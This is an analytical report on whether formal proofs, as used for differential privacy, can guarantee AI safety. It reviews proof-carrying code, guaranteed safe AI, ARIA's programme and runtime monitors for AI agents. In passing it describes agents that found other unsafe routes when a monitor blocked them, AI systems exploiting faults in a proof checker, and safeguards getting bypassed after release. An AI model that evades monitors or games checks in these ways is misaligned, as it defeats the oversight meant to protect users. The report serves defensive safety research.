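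Proofs that a working checker had examined do seem to have prevented the errors they were meant to prevent. HACL*, an older cryptographic library that Bhargavan helped to develop and that Firefox and Linux use, has the longest record. Bhargavan says that in nine years its developers twice had to correct a specification, while users more often found bugs in the unverified connecting code. That code is about 1,800 lines long, compared with 135,000 lines generated from verified sources, so reviewers know where to look first.

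## What the privacy record implies for proofs of AI safety

Some researchers want to extend formal proofs from software libraries to the safety of whole AI systems. Differential privacy is a useful test case because companies have already applied it to AI models and outsiders have had years to look for failures. Neither supporters nor critics of these proposals base their arguments on this comparison, so this report infers the parallels from the evidence on both subjects.

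### Machines that demand a proof

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that people can be sure of controlling a superhuman AI only if it consists of programs with a proof of safety attached. Their proposal is a four-step version of proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis.

1. AI discovers a useful method, typically by training a neural network.
2. People, with help from AI, write a formal specification of what the program must and must not do.
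3. AI writes an ordinary program that does the same job, together with a proof that it meets the specification.
4. The hardware checks the proof and refuses to run any program without a valid one.

Tegmark and Omohundro consider neural networks too messy to verify, so the deployed programs would generally be ordinary code. Other AI systems would work out what a trained network has learned and rewrite it in that form. Nobody would need to trust the AI that wrote the proof, because checking a proof is far easier than finding one. They mention a proof checker that is only 300 lines long.

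They argue that nothing short of a proof is enough, based on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof. They reason that because computers have finitely many states, any safety property without a proof can be violated, and a powerful AI may find out how. This is correct for a machine that the axioms describe completely, because someone could in principle check every state, and the list of results would be a proof. But that list could be too long for any computer to store, and in practice a missing proof may only mean that nobody has found it yet.

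Tegmark and Omohundro also write that even the most powerful AI can't fake safety by proving a false theorem. The faults that AI systems found in Lean's proof checker in 2026 show how an AI could get a false theorem accepted, so their plan needs a checker that is very small and heavily tested.

They suggest starting with easier goals, such as computers that nobody can enter without a password. Another is privacy, which for them includes encrypted communication and proofs about "which information is revealed under which circumstances". Such proofs are close to what differential privacy offers.

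### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), whose co-authors include Tegmark and Omohundro, presents a broader version of the idea. It allows neural networks and accepts a limit on the probability of harm instead of a proof that harm is impossible. A guarantee has three parts: a world model that describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, a safety specification that describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that shows that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

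For a machine that makes DNA to order, the world model would describe how molecular structure relates to disease. The specification would require the machine to reject dangerous sequences, and the verifier would have to show that the risk from any accepted sequence stays below a set limit.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't give this kind of assurance. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. The researchers grade each part of a guarantee by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The last column of the table shows where differential privacy seems to belong.

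| Part | Low levels | High levels | Differential privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | None, or a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | 4: proved consistent with the laws of physics; 5: unnecessary, because the specification covers all possible worlds | 5 |
| Specification (0–7) | Human judgement, or plain language that an AI interprets | 6: a comprehensive formal definition of safety; 7: everything people might want | 3: a limited property that is fairly easy to define |
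| Verifier (0–10) | Tests of various kinds | 9: a proven limit on the probability of failure; 10: the same, with a proof that people can read | 9 or 10 for the proof, much lower for an audit |

Differential privacy thus rates highest on two of the three parts because it guarantees little in the third. A guarantee that a chatbot never gives harmful advice would have to cover far more. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that whether advice turns out to be harmful can depend on many facts about the world, and that people disagree about what counts as harm.

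Errors in the world model also accumulate. If the model is wrong with probability at most q at each step, a system proved safe will stay safe for n steps with probability at least (1 − q)^n. If q is 1 in 1,000, this lower bound is 90% for 100 steps but 37% for 1,000. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring whether the world still behaves as the model predicts and keeping a simpler backup system ready to take over.

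### Where the work stands in 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded research on these ideas since mid-2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple initially directed. The programme's aims were to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does.

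The programme has since changed course. In its revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. ARIA also cancelled the part of the programme meant to develop specialised AI and moved its £18 million to tools for modelling and proof. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general-purpose models had improved so fast that many of the necessary abilities would probably arrive anyway.

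The first applications are in cybersecurity, and Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall. An earlier US military research programme offers a good precedent, since verified components such as the seL4 operating system kernel withstood sustained attacks by professional testers, even on a crewed helicopter. Ammann hopes to move on to energy, transport and medical devices, but the current programme ends in late 2027. For now, the work is mostly using AI to build trustworthy software, a more modest aim than proving that a powerful AI is safe.

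Such proofs are still uncommon. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), a thesis on AI-written proofs, notes that verification "remains rare in production systems". When Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, consulted more than 20 leaders and experts, formal verification of security properties came ninth in importance. The aim there is to block specific actions, such as an AI copying data out of a system without permission. Protected processors of the kind that Google uses for Gboard came fourth. (One co-author runs a company that sells monitoring tools for AI agents and could benefit from the recommendations, as the paper discloses.)

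### Checking what an agent plans to do

Many AI systems now work as agents, which take actions such as editing files, sending messages or paying bills. An agent's plan may be easier to verify than the neural network that produced it. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies related to this approach.

They treat a plan as a finite list of actions and a safety property as a logical formula about the order and circumstances of those actions, such as a rule that an agent must authenticate a user before it opens any data. A program can check a plan against this rule without any information about how the agent reached the plan. If the plan breaks the rule, another program blocks it or requests a new one.

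The main difficulty is translating requirements from ordinary language into formulas. Language models usually get the grammar of the formal language right, but on one benchmark only 24.8% to 34.2% of their translations had the right meaning. When a translation is wrong, the verifier can correctly prove that a plan obeys the wrong rule. Privacy proofs have had the same problem. For example, the published design for embedding aggregation used the wrong sensitivity.

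Dantas and colleagues consider runtime monitoring the most mature method. It checks an agent's actions as the agent works, and in one study of household agents it reduced unsafe actions by about 65%. But its guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences, and steps that are safe individually can combine to cause harm. For example, an agent may be allowed to read a patient's file and to send email, but it should not email the file to a stranger.

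Blocking actions can also leave an agent unable to do its job, a problem Dantas and colleagues call the verifier tax. In their study of agents that handle customer transactions, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes.

The finding comes from a single study, which rates the certainty of the evidence as very low for seven of its nine main conclusions. The figures could therefore change a lot with newer models. Still, none of the approaches it reviewed combined sound proofs with completeness, scale, correct meaning and usefulness.

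### What carries over from privacy

A guarantee covers only the property in its definition, even if its name suggests more. VaultGemma can complete a widely copied passage without violating its formal privacy guarantee, and a system that provably keeps out anyone without a password does not stop a malicious employee who has one. Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) gives the example of the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Engineers verified that the lander's software would not fail because of its own bugs, but they had not proved that the lander would land safely. By one estimate, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk that a Mars mission fails.

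A guarantee can also be too narrow for the harm people care about. In privacy, developers protect single sequences, while people worry about everything that reveals their secret. The equivalent for agents is to protect single actions rather than the whole task. Approving each action doesn't limit the total harm from a task, just as an epsilon per answer doesn't limit the total privacy loss when the number of questions is unlimited.

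Weak parameters can make a true guarantee almost worthless. Suppose a verifier proves that each action of an agent has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing harm. If the agent takes 1,000 actions a day, it could have up to a 10% chance of causing harm each day, and after ten days the proof no longer limits the risk. As with epsilon, readers need the total over the whole period of use. A developer who quotes only the figure for one action can mislead customers even if that figure is correct.

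Finally, someone other than the developer has to test the finished system. Tegmark and Omohundro write that passing tests is necessary but not sufficient for safety, and that mathematical proofs can provide the missing evidence. The audit of Backpropagation Clipping suggests that a proof is not sufficient either, since the published proof did not reveal the faulty code. A proof about an AI agent would depend on at least as much unproved code, including the programs that translate the agent's rules and carry out its actions.

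### Advantages that most safety properties lack

Differential privacy needs no model of the world, because it holds for every dataset and every attacker. Its guarantee does depend on an accurate description of the machine, but engineers can inspect and correct a program. A safety proof for an AI medical or political adviser would need a world model that includes human bodies or voters, whose behaviour nobody has fully described.

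Some safety properties are similar to privacy in this respect. Dalrymple and colleagues explain that a verifier without a world model can still prove things about how a system's outputs relate to its inputs. For example, it could prove that a program never opens a network connection, but not that the program never helps anyone commit fraud, because the same letter may be honest or fraudulent depending on who sends it.

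The definition of differential privacy fits on one line, yet developers have published epsilons without stating the unit of privacy, and add-or-remove and replace relations give different epsilons for the same training run. Definitions of harm or deception are much longer and more disputed, so they leave more room for such ambiguities. Competent readers can agree on whether one probability exceeds e^ε times another plus δ, but they may disagree about whether a case counts as harm or deception.

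Auditors can attack a private model and get a number to compare directly with the stated epsilon. Testers can also refute a claimed limit on the rate of harmful actions by observing a higher rate, but only if they know what conditions the limit covers. Serious harms are rare and dangerous to stage. Even under realistic conditions, testers would need about three million trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million. Privacy audits are easier because auditors can plant as many harmless canaries as they like and choose the worst case.

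Another difference is that an attacker cannot get around differential privacy by asking a different question, because its limit covers every possible output. A list of forbidden actions leaves all other actions open, and the agents in the transaction study used some of them. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly warn that a measure of harm that works well in ordinary situations may fail once an AI optimises against it.

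### Does difficulty with privacy mean that safety proofs will fail?

The pessimistic argument is that differential privacy is close to the easiest property to guarantee formally. If developers still struggle to provide a strong privacy guarantee for a large language model after two decades of research on the mathematics, they have little chance with a property that is harder to guarantee and less studied.

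Dickson reaches a similar conclusion without relying on privacy. Mathematical proofs apply to systems of symbols, so a proof about the physical world is only as good as the model and the measurements behind it. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, which is far short of predicting what a new virus would do to a person over several years. Hatfield-Dodds makes the same objection to proofs about DNA in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, arguing that biologists don't know what much of the RNA in the human body does.

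Defenders of the proposals answer that Dickson attacks a stronger claim than they make. Martinez Suñe points out in a comment that guaranteed safe AI doesn't require a failure rate of zero, only a calculable limit on that rate. According to another comment on Dickson's essay, a DNA machine could check orders against a list of known pathogens without simulating a human body. Both replies are fair, but the second makes the guarantee less useful. A machine that provably refuses to make the listed pathogens may still make others, much as a filter that blocks exact copies of training text lets near copies through.

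The defenders have a harder time with human behaviour. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests that the approach could help once AI systems are so good at exploiting human psychology that people can no longer safely deal with them directly. A commenter asked how to write a specification against such manipulation, or a model of the human mind that errs only on the side of caution. Dalrymple and colleagues propose including every way a person might behave in the model. That would be sound, but a verifier that allows for every possible reaction might have to reject almost everything the AI says.

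*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) argues that the problem is one of principle. A case's complexity here is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Hasan proves that, for any fixed set of axioms and large enough n, no proof can show both that a case complies with a policy and that its complexity exceeds n. Hasan concludes that no verifier can certify all compliant cases above some level of complexity.

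The conclusion does not follow from the theorem. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that nobody can prove the complexity, but compliance may still be easy to check. If the policy is that an answer must be shorter than 100 words, a verifier can count the words however complex the case is. DP-SGD's proof likewise covers every dataset, including the most complex ones. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from the Cambridge research centre CSER, describes how popular accounts also made an earlier impossibility result sound like a refutation of the whole field. Hasan himself advises attaching a proof to each output, which is compatible with what Tegmark and Omohundro want.

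The privacy record supports only part of the pessimistic argument. It shows that guarantees often cover less than their names suggest and that implementations can fail, and both problems are likely to be worse for more complicated properties. But the main obstacle to strong privacy has been the noise it requires, which makes large models less useful. A verified firewall needs no noise and can work as well as an unverified one, so the difficulty of private training is poor evidence about proofs of ordinary software. Dickson's point about models is a stronger argument against proofs of real-world safety.

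### Exact claims and cheaper proofs

On an optimistic reading of the same record, researchers found so many failures because the claims were exact. An audit can refute a stated epsilon but not a company's claim that it "takes privacy seriously". Most of the errors could be fixed, and none overturned the basic theorems about differential privacy.

The privacy record suggests that precise safety claims are modestly useful, because outsiders can try to disprove a precise claim even if the proof behind it is imperfect. The record doesn't show that all the important failures have been found, since outsiders found many of the known ones only where the code or design was public.

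The other reason for optimism is that proofs now take less work. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how its author, a formal-methods specialist, used a group of AI agents on consumer subscriptions to build a verified system in five weeks, from the application down to a chip design ready for manufacture. The paper does not claim that others would get the same result. Together with lean-zip, which ten AI agents wrote, it is good evidence that AI has made some proofs much easier to produce. Dickson predicted in 2024 that AI would give major help with the gravest threats only once it was superintelligent, if at all. That now looks too pessimistic for proofs about code, though Dickson had expected AI to help with those and was more doubtful about models and specifications.

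Making proofs easier to produce would solve only some of the problems that privacy researchers met. Proofs could reveal a miscalculated sensitivity or a faulty privacy accountant before anyone trains a model. But an epsilon of 1 would require just as much noise, and researchers would still have to choose whether the unit of privacy should be a sequence or a person. For AI agents, they would similarly have to decide what counts as harm and over how long a period. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the proofs, trust will depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions, which part of ARIA's programme aims to help people write and check.

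Someone also has to show that a proof applies to the system in use. Dickson asks how customers could know that the machine in front of them, or a chatbot on the internet, is the one that a company verified. Dalrymple and colleagues expect proof certificates to need "minimal trust", but Dickson replies that customers would need continuous physical inspections. Gboard's public log and protected processors partly solve this problem, though so far only for small models. The method isn't specific to privacy, so developers could also use it to show that an agent's actions pass through a verified monitor.
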